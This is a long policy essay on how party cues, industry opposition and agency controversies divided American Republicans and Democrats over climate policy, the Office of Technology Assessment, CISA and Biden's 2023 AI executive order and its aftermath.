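In the week before the Senate rejected the resolution in March, Fox News ran more prime-time segments on the plan than CNN and MSNBC combined. But only about a third of Republicans were regular viewers. If that share held in both rounds, support among all Republicans fell by about 21 points. It would have fallen by 15 if Fox viewers had changed their minds only as much as other Republicans, so the additional fall among Fox viewers accounts for about 6 of the 21 points. Fox may not have caused even those 6 points, because its viewers may follow politics more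 closely and hear the same criticism elsewhere.

Republicans could also have reacted to the plan itself. The resolution included living-wage jobs, stronger collective bargaining and money for higher education, none of which the survey's description had mentioned. Conservatives who liked the description in December might have disliked the resolution in April because of these additions, not because of Ocasio-Cortez.

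In *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue*, McConnell (2022) tested whether the name alone changed support for a climate policy. She surveyed 1,203 people in rural counties of eleven western states in early 2021. Adding the phrase "the Green New Deal" to a description of a climate and jobs policy cut support by 9.1 percentage points, though the question named no party or politician. Telling people about climate damage in their own region did not undo the effect. The slogan had become a party cue within about two years. Fewer than 1% of those invited responded, so the exact size of the effect may differ across the rural West as a whole.

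### Industry, think tanks and costs

The rival account traces the party split to the companies that stood to lose from climate policy. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued that industry groups, conservative think tanks and a small number of scientists deliberately spread doubt about climate science, and that journalists helped by giving both sides equal treatment. The American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* likewise describes corporations and conservatives spending large sums to sow uncertainty. On this view, Republicans would have turned against climate policy no matter who advocated it.

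Merkley and Stecula dispute that the campaign reached many voters directly. In the coverage they studied from 1984 to 2014, people who denied climate science never appeared in more than a quarter of articles. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but only 16% of their messages denied the science, mostly around the time of Kyoto. The share of coverage that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from almost 45% in 1997 to about 10% in 2014, while Republican voters were becoming more sceptical.

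But a campaign can influence politicians without reaching voters. In 2010 Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary by a wide margin. Americans for Prosperity, a group founded by the oil and chemicals billionaires Charles and David Koch, was asking candidates to sign a pledge against climate taxes. Supporting a climate bill was visibly risky for Republicans in Congress. The Breakthrough Institute essay concedes that organised opposition may well have influenced Republican officeholders. If so, donors and companies were behind part of the influence that party leaders seem to have had on voters. That would also help explain why Republicans so seldom spoke up for climate action in the news, leaving the subject to Democrats.

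Costs mattered too, but they did not always fall along party lines. West Virginia had two Democratic senators in 1997, and many of the 44 House Democrats who opposed the 2009 bill came from districts that depended on coal, oil or farming. As voters in these places later moved towards the Republicans, for many reasons besides climate, the regional conflict became a partisan one. This would have happened to some extent even with a less divisive spokesman than Gore.

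But money alone does not decide the matter. The 2022 Inflation Reduction Act passed without any Republican votes, although Republican districts later received much of the clean-energy investment it encouraged. Voters also seem to care fairly little about what a programme costs. *Cost Sensitivity, Partisan Cues, and Support for the Green New Deal* (Benegal and Green, 2022) showed 2,008 adults six climate policies and randomly varied the stated cost. For five of the policies, the cost made little difference. Support for the sixth, a fund to help places adapt to extreme weather, fell from 52% with no cost shown to 41% at the medium and high costs. The experiment concerned government spending, so it is weak evidence of how a coal miner would react to losing his job.

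Benegal and Green also found that people preferred the policies their own party had endorsed. This finding is weaker because they did not randomly assign which party endorsed each policy. Democrats who liked a green jobs guarantee may have liked the guarantee itself.

### How much the spokesman explains

Gore probably widened and sped up the division among voters, but he did not start it. Politicians were dividing over climate before he became famous for it, and the public debate of 1997 had already begun to separate their voters. The share of Republicans who believed that the effects of warming had begun fell by about 8 points between 2001 and 2008, the period in which his film came out. It fell faster in the next two years, when a president and a large majority in Congress were trying to pass a climate law.

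In McConnell's experiment, a Democratic label reduced support for a climate policy by about 9 points in a mostly non-Democratic population. The effect on Republicans alone was probably larger, but even an effect twice as large would be far smaller than the 56-point gap over federal climate action. This comparison understates the influence of party cues in one respect, because after decades of them, a Republican may oppose a climate policy even when it has no label.

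Democratic politicians as a group therefore account for more of the party split than Gore does, and Republican politicians' response accounts for much of the rest. Industry's main contribution was probably to make that response hostile and keep it hostile. The evidence doesn't show what percentage of the blame each deserves. With a different spokesman, climate advocates might have had several years of calmer debate, but he might also have attracted less attention. Merkley and Stecula consider Gore a poor messenger, but they also credit him with doing more than anyone to make the public notice the issue.

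### Where AI differs

Fossil fuel companies were fighting policies designed to shrink the market for their main product. AI audits and incident reports would cost frontier developers money and time, but the companies could go on selling their models. Some of their chief executives have called for regulation, as AP reported in September 2026, whereas coal producers had little to gain from a cap on emissions. (The ozone treaty, which a later section examines, is a more hopeful precedent for rules that industry came to accept.)

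Industry support may not be enough to keep a policy bipartisan, though. In 2007, General Electric, DuPont, Duke Energy and other large companies formed a coalition to lobby for cap and trade, but only eight House Republicans voted for a cap-and-trade bill two years later. Businesses that favour regulation may also fight over its terms. Technology companies that want a single national set of rules, for example, are fighting over state AI laws.

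The costs of AI safety rules would also fall in different places from those of climate policy. Most leading American frontier developers are headquartered in West Coast states that vote Democratic. No Republican region depends on unaudited AI models the way West Virginia depended on coal, so a Republican senator has less reason to oppose audits to protect local employers. Data centres are more widely spread, but a rule on testing models need not restrict where companies build data centres.

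By the time the parties had fully divided over climate change, advocates could cite the agreement of nearly all climate scientists that humans were warming the planet. AI researchers still disagree about how likely advanced systems are to cause a catastrophe, so AI safety advocates have no comparable consensus to cite, and voters have none to check a politician's claims against. Trump has already likened warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, and the lack of consensus makes him harder to rebut.

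## How two technology agencies lost Republican support

Voters and legislators who can't check a technical claim could rely on an official body of experts, provided both parties trust it. Congress has created several such bodies, and two of them show how that trust can fail. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wrote reports for Congress from 1974 to 1995. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has helped protect American computer networks since 2018. Republicans helped found both agencies and later tried to shrink or close them.

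### Senator Kennedy and the founding of OTA

In the 1960s members of both parties complained that most of their technical advice came from the administration whose projects they were supposed to judge. Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that Congress set up its own office to study new technologies, which became the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The House passed the bill in 1972 by 256 votes to 118. According to *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle 1995), Democrats favoured it by 180 to 39 and Republicans opposed it by 79 to 76. The Senate approved it by voice vote and Richard Nixon signed it. OTA therefore began with substantial support from both parties.

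Congress put six senators and six representatives on the governing board of the Office of Technology Assessment, half from each party. But the chair alternated between the Senate and the House, not between the parties, so one party could hold it for years.

OTA's most important patron was Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat. Keiper (2005) writes in *Science and Congress* that OTA would never have received its first funding without him. Kennedy chaired the board for its first two years and again from 1977. Before OTA opened, the conservative magazine National Review feared that he would make it a "political weapon". OTA's first study, on generic drugs, gave such critics some grounds for this fear. Kennedy proposed it to settle a dispute in his own health subcommittee, and the board approved it without waiting for OTA's outside advisers to meet.

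Board members also placed their own aides on OTA's staff. In May 1977 Daddario, by then OTA's director, abruptly resigned, and newspapers reported that Kennedy had forced him out to make room for a former aide. A week later a Republican left the board, calling it a "one-man operation". A prominent Democrat on the board made a similar complaint. Kennedy denied trying to take over, and Daddario denied that anyone had forced him out, but the suspicion lasted. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes a 1980 book by the journalist Donald Lambro, which claimed that OTA's reports were always in line with Kennedy's views.

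### Neutral reports and missile defence

OTA's next director, Russell Peterson, was a former Republican governor of Delaware. He took control of hiring away from the board, over the objections of one powerful senator from each party. Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican on the board, attacked him over a plan to study population growth and contraception. Peterson resigned in early 1979, after less than a year and a half as director, but OTA kept its independent staff.

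John Gibbons, a physicist, ran OTA for the next 14 years. In its mature form, OTA accepted a committee chair's request only if the committee's senior minority member agreed, and the board had to approve each study. Staff consulted about 2,000 outside experts a year and put people with opposing interests on their advisory panels. The reports described several policy options without recommending any.

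Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, traces this caution to OTA's place in government. Experts who work for a single leader have a reason to take that leader's side. OTA answered to many legislators in both parties, any of whom might turn against it, so staying neutral was safest. This approach seems to have worked. *The Political Economy of Expertise* (Cato Unbound, 2019) cites a 1991 study by two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, which found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible.

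The main exception was missile defence. In April 1984, a year after Ronald Reagan announced his programme, OTA published a paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist working under contract who later became Barack Obama's defence secretary. Carter wrote that the chance of a working shield was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation". The Pentagon and the White House protested, and the administration accused OTA of revealing secrets, but the accusation did not hold up.

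The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called OTA's quality controls as careful as those of its sister agencies but accused at least one OTA division of setting out to discredit Reagan's programme. Carter's paper had skipped the usual advisory panels, which made the accusation easier to believe. But OTA's more balanced 1985 report and its very long 1988 report angered Republicans too. The 1988 report concluded that the system would stop at best a modest fraction of Soviet missiles, and Democrats used it to argue for cuts. That year, Republican senator Jesse Helms said OTA had long ago lost any claim to objectivity.

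OTA could use its procedures to show that it had heard all sides, but Reagan's supporters still found its conclusion unacceptable. An AI testing agency would face the same problem if it found a dangerous flaw in a model the president had praised.

### The closure of 1995

In November 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress after promising to cut its spending. Connie Mack of Florida, who chaired the Senate subcommittee in charge of Congress's own budget, planned to end funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), about $22 million a year. Critics said OTA's reports took too long, typically 18 to 24 months, and duplicated the work of other agencies.

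Amo Houghton, a New York Republican on OTA's board, proposed moving it into the Library of Congress with $15 million a year. The House first rejected his plan by a single vote, which caused an uproar over procedure, then adopted it in June 1995 by 220 votes to 204 (AIP, *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote*, 1995). The Senate rejected a similar plan in July by 54 to 45. Negotiators from the two houses then sided with the Senate, and OTA closed on 29 September.

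The table compares three House votes. The 1995 party figures come from matching the names in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) to their parties, and the party figures for the last vote come from io9's *A Key Reason Why U.S. Politicians Don't Understand Science*.

| House vote | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour | Party difference |
|---|---|---|---|
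| Creating OTA, 1972 | 76 of 155 (49%) | 180 of 219 (82%) | 33 |
| Keeping OTA with less money, 1995 | 31 of 229 (14%) | 189 of 194 (97%) | 84 |
| Reviving OTA with $2.5 million, 2014 | 9 of 226 (4%) | 155 of 186 (83%) | 79 |

Some of OTA's Republican defenders in 1995 knew it well. Houghton had served on its board for years, and Hatch, who had driven out Peterson, joined Kennedy in sponsoring the Senate plan to save it. OTA's two-party board had therefore won it some Republican support, but the board had only six Republican seats. Most other members of Congress had little contact with OTA because it worked mainly for committee chairs, and Democrats had chaired every House committee for forty years. Many of the Republicans who arrived in 1995 hardly knew that OTA existed.

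### Whether OTA was just an easy cut

The rival explanation is that the new Republican majority closed OTA to look frugal without offending any powerful group. Bimber's later article, *The Death of an Agency* (1998), calls the closure "budget symbolism" and argues that Republicans picked OTA for its tiny budget, low visibility and lack of a constituency. AIP's *On the Edge* (1995) reports that Congressional Quarterly had called OTA "an easy kill" for the same reasons.

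The budget figures support this account. Republican leaders wanted to save $200 million from a budget of $2.4 billion, and OTA cost less than 1% of that budget. The House bill was already $26 million below its spending limit, so Republicans could have kept OTA at full cost without exceeding it. The final agreement set aside $3.6 million for the shutdown, according to the Congressional Record (1995), leaving a saving of about $18 million in the first year. The same agreement also cut $18 million from the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditing agency, without closing it.

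The symbolic value of cutting the budget explains the later votes less well. By 2014, blocking $2.5 million could do little for anyone's reputation for thrift, yet almost every Republican voted against reviving OTA. A similar attempt in 2018 failed 217 to 195, largely along party lines, according to Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn't Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018). However, Republicans may have been voting against both amendments' Democratic sponsors, or against any new spending.

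Congress did pay for similar work elsewhere. From 2002 it encouraged its auditing agency (since renamed the Government Accountability Office) to assess technologies. In 2019, at Congress's direction, that agency set up an office to do this and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140, close to OTA's old limit of 143 employees. This suggests that Republicans objected more to OTA than to technology assessment, but it is also consistent with their argument in 1995 that existing agencies could do the job.

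Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, wrote just after Congress defunded it in 1995 that the agency was small and had got lost in a political rush to cut spending. More recently, he told CSRL (2026), a research group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, that OTA's prominent work on subjects like missile defence was part of the trouble. Keiper likewise found that many leading Republicans thought OTA was too liberal, though they rarely said so in public.

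OTA's size probably explains why Republicans could close it so easily, and its reputation helps explain why so few of them tried to save it. If five more senators had sided with OTA, both houses would have been on record for keeping it. OTA might have won those votes if it had had a better reputation among Republicans.

### CISA and the 2020 election

CISA started with wider support than OTA. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill to create it from an existing office in the Department of Homeland Security. The House passed the bill by voice vote and the Senate by unanimous consent, and Donald Trump signed it in November 2018. The agency's first director, Christopher Krebs, was a Trump appointee. CISA warns companies, hospitals, utilities and state governments about attacks on their computers and helps them respond, and most of its services are voluntary.

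After Trump lost the 2020 election, he claimed that fraud had caused his defeat. On 12 November, CISA published a joint statement with state and local election officials and voting machine companies that called the election the most secure in American history. CISA's director, Chris Krebs, also publicly rejected claims that voting machines had been manipulated. Trump fired him on 17 November, calling the statement highly inaccurate.

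Republicans in Congress did not immediately follow Trump. In July 2021 the Senate confirmed Jen Easterly, Joe Biden's choice for CISA director, without opposition. In 2022 Congress expanded CISA's powers with a law that Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, helped write. The law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. Incident reporting rules now under discussion would place a similar requirement on frontier AI developers. CISA's budget grew from about $2 billion in 2020 to about $2.9 billion in 2023.

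CISA lost more Republican support over its work on online falsehoods. During the 2020 campaign, election officials reported false posts about voting to CISA, whose staff forwarded the reports to social media companies. This happened under Trump, but CISA enlarged its team on false information in 2021, under Biden. Republicans came to see the work as part of a Democratic campaign to silence conservatives. In a June 2023 report, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee accused CISA of colluding with technology companies to censor Americans.

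CISA replied that it had censored nobody, because the companies applied their own rules and could ignore what it sent. Its critics answered that a company may not feel free to ignore a government agency. A federal appeals court ruled in October 2023 that CISA had probably violated the right to free speech. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown they had a right to sue, so it did not decide whether CISA had violated free speech.

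CISA had stopped forwarding posts before the 2022 elections, but this did little to win back its critics. In September 2023 about half of House Republicans, more than 100 members, voted for an amendment to cut the agency's budget by a quarter. It failed because the other half joined Democrats in voting against it.

### CISA's losses since 2025

After Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration suspended staff who had worked on election security and false information. In April he ordered an investigation of Krebs and a review of CISA's conduct over the previous six years, which included nearly two years of his first term. CISA had roughly 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 and about 2,400 a year later.

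CISA would probably have lost people anyway, because Trump was reducing the whole federal workforce, but it shrank by nearly a third in 2025 while the federal civilian workforce shrank by about a tenth. The White House justified its proposal to cut $491 million and more than 1,000 posts from CISA for the 2026 budget year by accusing the agency of having been more interested in censorship than in protecting the country's systems. Work on false information had always taken up a small part of CISA's budget, so cuts of that size had to fall mostly on other work.

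Republicans in Congress were less hostile to CISA than the White House was. The House Appropriations Committee, which they controlled, proposed cutting its budget by about $135 million, little more than a quarter of the cut Trump wanted. Businesses and state governments use CISA's services, so their representatives had a reason to protect it, whereas OTA had no such customers outside Congress.

### What delayed the loss of support

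OTA was associated with a Democrat, its founder Kennedy, before it had published anything. That kind of association can weaken when the founder loses control. Peterson removed Kennedy's main means of influence within months, and by 1991 OTA was well regarded in both parties, except on missile defence. CISA's partisan association came from a task it took on after it was founded. Dropping the task did not help much, perhaps because critics saw the earlier work as evidence of what CISA would do given the chance.

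CISA also lost the support of Trump, who had created the agency as president and later criticized it. In the trade experiment described earlier, people reacted more to their own party's opposition than to the other party's endorsement. If attitudes to agencies work the same way, Trump's criticism would have hurt CISA more among Republicans than Biden's support for it.

OTA's independent staff and the rule that gave the minority party a say over requests probably did most to delay its decline. It survived for 18 years after the row over Kennedy and 11 years after Carter's paper. The board had equal numbers from each party, but this had not prevented the row because members could still appoint their own aides. CISA had no two-party board, and the president could dismiss its director at will. Its unanimous founding protected it for less time, as half of House Republicans voted for a deep cut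 less than five years after Trump signed the law that created it.

Congress never repealed the permanent statute that created OTA, but the agency has had no money since early 1996. Congress could also close an AI agency that depends on a yearly budget by not funding it.

Narrower duties would probably have protected CISA better. The 2018 law gave it a broad mission to protect critical infrastructure, which the government had defined since 2017 to include election systems. CISA's leaders could therefore argue that false claims about voting threatened infrastructure. An AI testing agency could expand its work in a similar way. Republicans and Democrats could both see the need for an agency whose legal task was to measure whether models can help people break into computers or make biological weapons. But if it also judged whether chatbots told the truth about politics, each party would have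 reason to fear what it would do when the other was in power.

### Renaming the AI Safety Institute

In late 2023, Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute, a small part of the Commerce Department that tested advanced models. On 3 June 2025, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. (Britain had dropped "Safety" from its own institute's name four months earlier.) Lutnick said people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" for too long, which suggests he wanted to separate the office from Biden's policies and from disputes like the one that had hurt CISA.

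The new centre kept much of its predecessor's work. It still makes voluntary agreements with frontier developers and tests models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to resist foreign rules that burden American companies. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The new name may have helped the testing work survive under an administration that distrusted the old name. But Lutnick changed the office's priorities at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the name mattered. Technology assessment similarly survived by moving to an agency that Republicans trusted more than OTA. The AI centre is less secure than that agency because no statute created it or its predecessor. Lutnick was able to rename it without asking Congress, and a later commerce secretary could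 close it the same way.

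## Biden's AI order and the Republican reaction

Republicans did not always distrust government work on AI safety. In December 2020, President Donald Trump signed an order on how federal agencies should use AI. Its principles included safety, privacy and civil rights, according to Digital Watch's *US president issues executive order on trustworthy AI in federal government*. The order covered only the government's own systems and placed no duties on companies. Joe Biden left it in force, but his own order of October 2023 did place duties on companies. Before the end of that year, Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order.

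### State legislators before the order

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how politicians saw AI before Biden took up the subject. In December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, they invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey. The offices of 129 legislators in 44 states answered, about 2% of those invited.

Nearly all of them (96%) wanted careful management of AI, and 65% thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, with no clear difference between the parties. The parties also did not clearly differ on making companies assess the risks of certain AI products, which 45% supported. They disagreed more about how far government should go, and about police and military uses of AI.

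| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of self-driving cars outweigh the benefits | 28% | 31% |
| Risks of police use of AI outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

The survey is better evidence of the disagreements than of the agreement. Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part, so a gap of less than roughly 18 points could be due to chance, and the survey could easily have missed a real gap of 10 or 15 points. Legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. But the 29-point gap over formal regulation is large enough to take seriously, and it existed almost two years before Biden's order.

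### What divided the parties in the states

Jacobson and colleagues also examined four episodes in which states enacted AI rules between 2019 and 2022. They identified four of what they call partisan triggers, features of a bill or its debate that lead legislators to fall back on party loyalties: how legislators define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy field the bill falls into.

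Idaho's legislature avoided a party fight in 2019 by shifting a bill's focus from bias to transparency. Courts were using software to estimate the risk of releasing defendants before trial, and the bill, by Representative Chaney, a Republican, would have required proof that such tools were unbiased. Another representative denied that they were biased. Chaney then argued that, whether or not they were, nobody outside the companies could see how the software weighed the facts it used. He dropped the requirement to prove the tools unbiased but kept the public's right to inspect them, including their trade secrets, and the bill passed unanimously.

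In Illinois, the parties began to divide when the rules for using AI in hiring became more demanding. A 2019 law, which both parties supported, required employers who used AI to assess video interviews to tell applicants and get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required employers who relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report their applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The amendment included no means of enforcement, and one Republican defended it as a minimal burden. But a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it, and some legislators said it would burden small businesses.

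In 2021, Colorado legislators debated a bill requiring insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination and report the results. The witnesses came from groups already associated with one party or the other. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for drastic changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

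A year later, Colorado restricted facial recognition with some Republican support. The bill covered schools as well as the police, so it was partly an education bill and not only a criminal justice bill, a field in which the parties have long disagreed. Some legislators who had loudly opposed the insurance bill voted for this one. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", in which a bill's promoters look for the policy field where it will meet the least resistance.

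The four triggers are hard to separate because several usually changed at once. The Illinois amendment introduced race as well as a reporting duty, and six academics testified for Colorado's facial recognition bill while only two witnesses testified against it. The study also covers only bills that passed, so it could have missed disputes that killed a bill. But Colorado's insurance vote shows that AI rules could split legislators along party lines more than two years before Biden's order.

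### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies that used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model from theft, and how it performed in red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

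Until official guidance on testing was ready, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether a model could help people make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. They didn't have to pass the tests or get permission before releasing a model.

The order also had a long section on equity and civil rights. It directed agencies to tackle discrimination by AI in criminal justice, public benefits, hiring and housing, and it cited an earlier Biden order on racial equity. The rules for developers were in a different section, but the order's definition of red-teaming listed "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws that testers might look for. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write the guidance on testing. Companies might therefore have ended up reporting on bias under the same rule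 that covered biological weapons.

Jacobson and colleagues did not apply their triggers to Biden's order, but most of the triggers fit it well. The order defined the problem partly as discrimination, a definition that Idaho's legislators had dropped to get agreement. It made reporting compulsory, as the divisive Illinois amendment had. It treated AI as a matter of civil rights and labour policy as well as national security, and its principles included support for collective bargaining. No Republican had to help write the order, and none had a personal reason to defend it.

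### Who was said to have shaped the order

There was also a dispute over who took part. About two weeks before Biden signed the order, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service, as Lazzaro (2023) recounted in Fortune. Open Philanthropy is a foundation that was financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It was closely associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of the movement's members regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity.

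The critics in Politico's report feared that these fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now. That complaint is not particularly conservative, but the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, retold the story as one about a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation. The label was easy to apply because Moskovitz had pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Trump.

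In December 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute with Open Philanthropy funding, had helped draft Biden's order. In a September 2024 letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited Politico's finding that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on developers (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz added that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million for work on AI risk and that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023. He also pointed out that Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic, a frontier developer that later fell out with the Trump administration.

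RAND said it had only offered initial recommendations for some provisions. Its spokesman told Politico that RAND researches important subjects and then shares the research, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). The order's match with RAND's six recommendations suggests influence, but a RAND official had presented them at a public Senate hearing, where either party could have taken them up.

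More details about the staff emerged after Biden left office. Matheny worked in Biden's White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in Ben Buchanan, a colleague from the research centre Matheny had founded at Georgetown University. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Open Philanthropy gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and his senior staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

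None of this shows that donors dictated the order, and the Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. Its article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* notes that Horizon says it doesn't promote particular policies or screen fellows for ideology. But Republicans could now easily see AI safety as a Democratic idea, because a Democratic president had worked with advisers paid for by a Democratic donor.

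### The "woke AI" objection

Many conservatives also came to associate AI safety with censorship. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* describes how the meaning of "AI safety" changed. The term originally meant preventing an advanced system from turning against humanity. As companies and police forces adopted AI, researchers used it for the danger that software would treat people unfairly because of their race or sex. After ChatGPT came out, it also covered the limits, or guardrails, that companies put on their products to reduce falsehoods and hate speech.

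Those guardrails sometimes produced absurd results, as when Google's image generator drew America's founding fathers as Black in early 2024. Critics on the right took such errors as proof that AI companies were building "woke" systems that put progressive views about race and sex ahead of the facts. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, argued that an AI should not be "taught to lie" and that safety meant removing such guardrails.

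Cruz applied the objection to Biden's order. He called NIST's future guidance "woke AI 'safety' standards" and described the order as a plan to decide "what content Americans can see and share". He compared the order to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's work on online falsehoods and said people involved in that work had also shaped the order.

Cruz was exaggerating, since the order gave no agency the power to decide what a chatbot may say, but the connection he drew had some basis. Companies had to report on tests of whether their models could "influence real or virtual events", a phrase vague enough to include political persuasion, and the order's definition of red-teaming included looking for discriminatory outputs. Kamala Harris, who led the administration's work on AI as vice president, had called disinformation one of the greatest threats to democracy. A 2024 RAND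 paper had also suggested that the government consider requiring AI companies to moderate content. A senator worried about censorship could reasonably ask how officials would use the test results.

### Repeal and the Paris speech

At a rally in late 2023, Trump promised to repeal the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Commerce Department's 90-day deadline to impose the reporting requirement had not yet passed, so he was reacting to the order's text or its author rather than to experience with the rules. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans called the order "dangerous" and said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", as Defense One (2024) reported. They promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead.

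Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda. Three days later he signed a replacement directing officials to review every action that agencies had taken under Biden's order and undo those that conflicted with the new policy, so agencies could keep the rest.

On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. The Journal reports that he also called Biden's administration too risk-averse and mocked a speech Harris had given at an earlier summit. According to AP News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025), Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry and promised that American AI would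 be free of ideological bias. He also objected to limits on speech.

### Whether the sponsor or the content drove Republicans away

Adam Thierer, a fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, said in the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order* that Biden's order "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed growing momentum for a bipartisan law. This fits Frances Lee's argument that a president's sponsorship of a policy gives the other party a reason to oppose it, even if that party has no settled view on it. Thierer also objected to the procedure, because he thought Biden should have worked with Congress before acting alone.

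But if Biden's order politicised AI in Congress, it did so gradually. Two weeks after he signed it, Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill with testing and reporting requirements for high-risk AI. In May 2024, Mehlman and Perault still found each party split over regulation.

The rival explanation is that Republicans objected to the order's contents. They had preferred lighter regulation in the 2021 survey, and in Colorado they had opposed AI rules based on racial equity. The Washington Examiner reported in 2024 that critics thought the order too strict and feared it would help China catch up. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* likewise treats the Paris speech as a rejection of precautionary regulation and limits on speech. These statements are limited evidence, because dislike of Biden could also have motivated them.

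What Trump's administration kept is more informative, because officials had to choose among Biden's policies.

| Part of Biden's AI policy | Under Trump |
|---|---|
| Government testing of advanced models, by agreement with developers | Kept, in an office with a new name |
| Compulsory reports from developers | Ended with the repeal |
| Testing of federal agencies' own high-risk AI systems before use | Kept in revised rules, April 2025 |
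| Equity provisions | Dropped |

Republicans objected to the content of Biden's AI policy as well as to its author. The Trump administration kept the testing, and for six months it left in place an order from Biden's last week that made federal land available for AI data centres. But it objected strongly to the equity provisions. In its July 2025 AI plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, while asking the government's testing office to keep checking advanced models for security dangers. Trump signed an order the same day to stop federal agencies from buying "woke" AI.

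The voluntary testing is harder to interpret. Republicans may have accepted it because it was no longer Biden's, or because it had never forced companies to do anything. The FRONTIER Act is hard to interpret too. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it with a Democrat, even though it applies above the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order and its outside audits go further than anything Biden required of developers. The new sponsor may explain the Republican support, but the bill also blocks some state rules, which many Republicans wanted.

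Trump nearly provided a better test in May 2026, when he planned to sign an order under which companies could voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Trump postponed the order indefinitely as executives were travelling to the ceremony. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had lobbied against it. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

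This order was not Biden's and its testing was voluntary, but it still met the objections about regulation and China that Republicans had raised in 2024, so at least some of the resistance did not depend on Biden. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would become a licensing system in practice, and that a future administration could make it compulsory. The second fear was about who might run the programme later, rather than about its sponsor or present terms.

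Other Republicans wanted to go much further than Biden had. More than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter that week urging Trump to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, 79% favoured government safety testing before release and 87% favoured letting the government block models that threaten national security. Support may be lower than these figures suggest, because campaign groups tend to word questions to help their cause. Kahn reports that the White House was also preventing Anthropic from giving more companies access to its Mythos model, although Biden's order had included no power to block a release.

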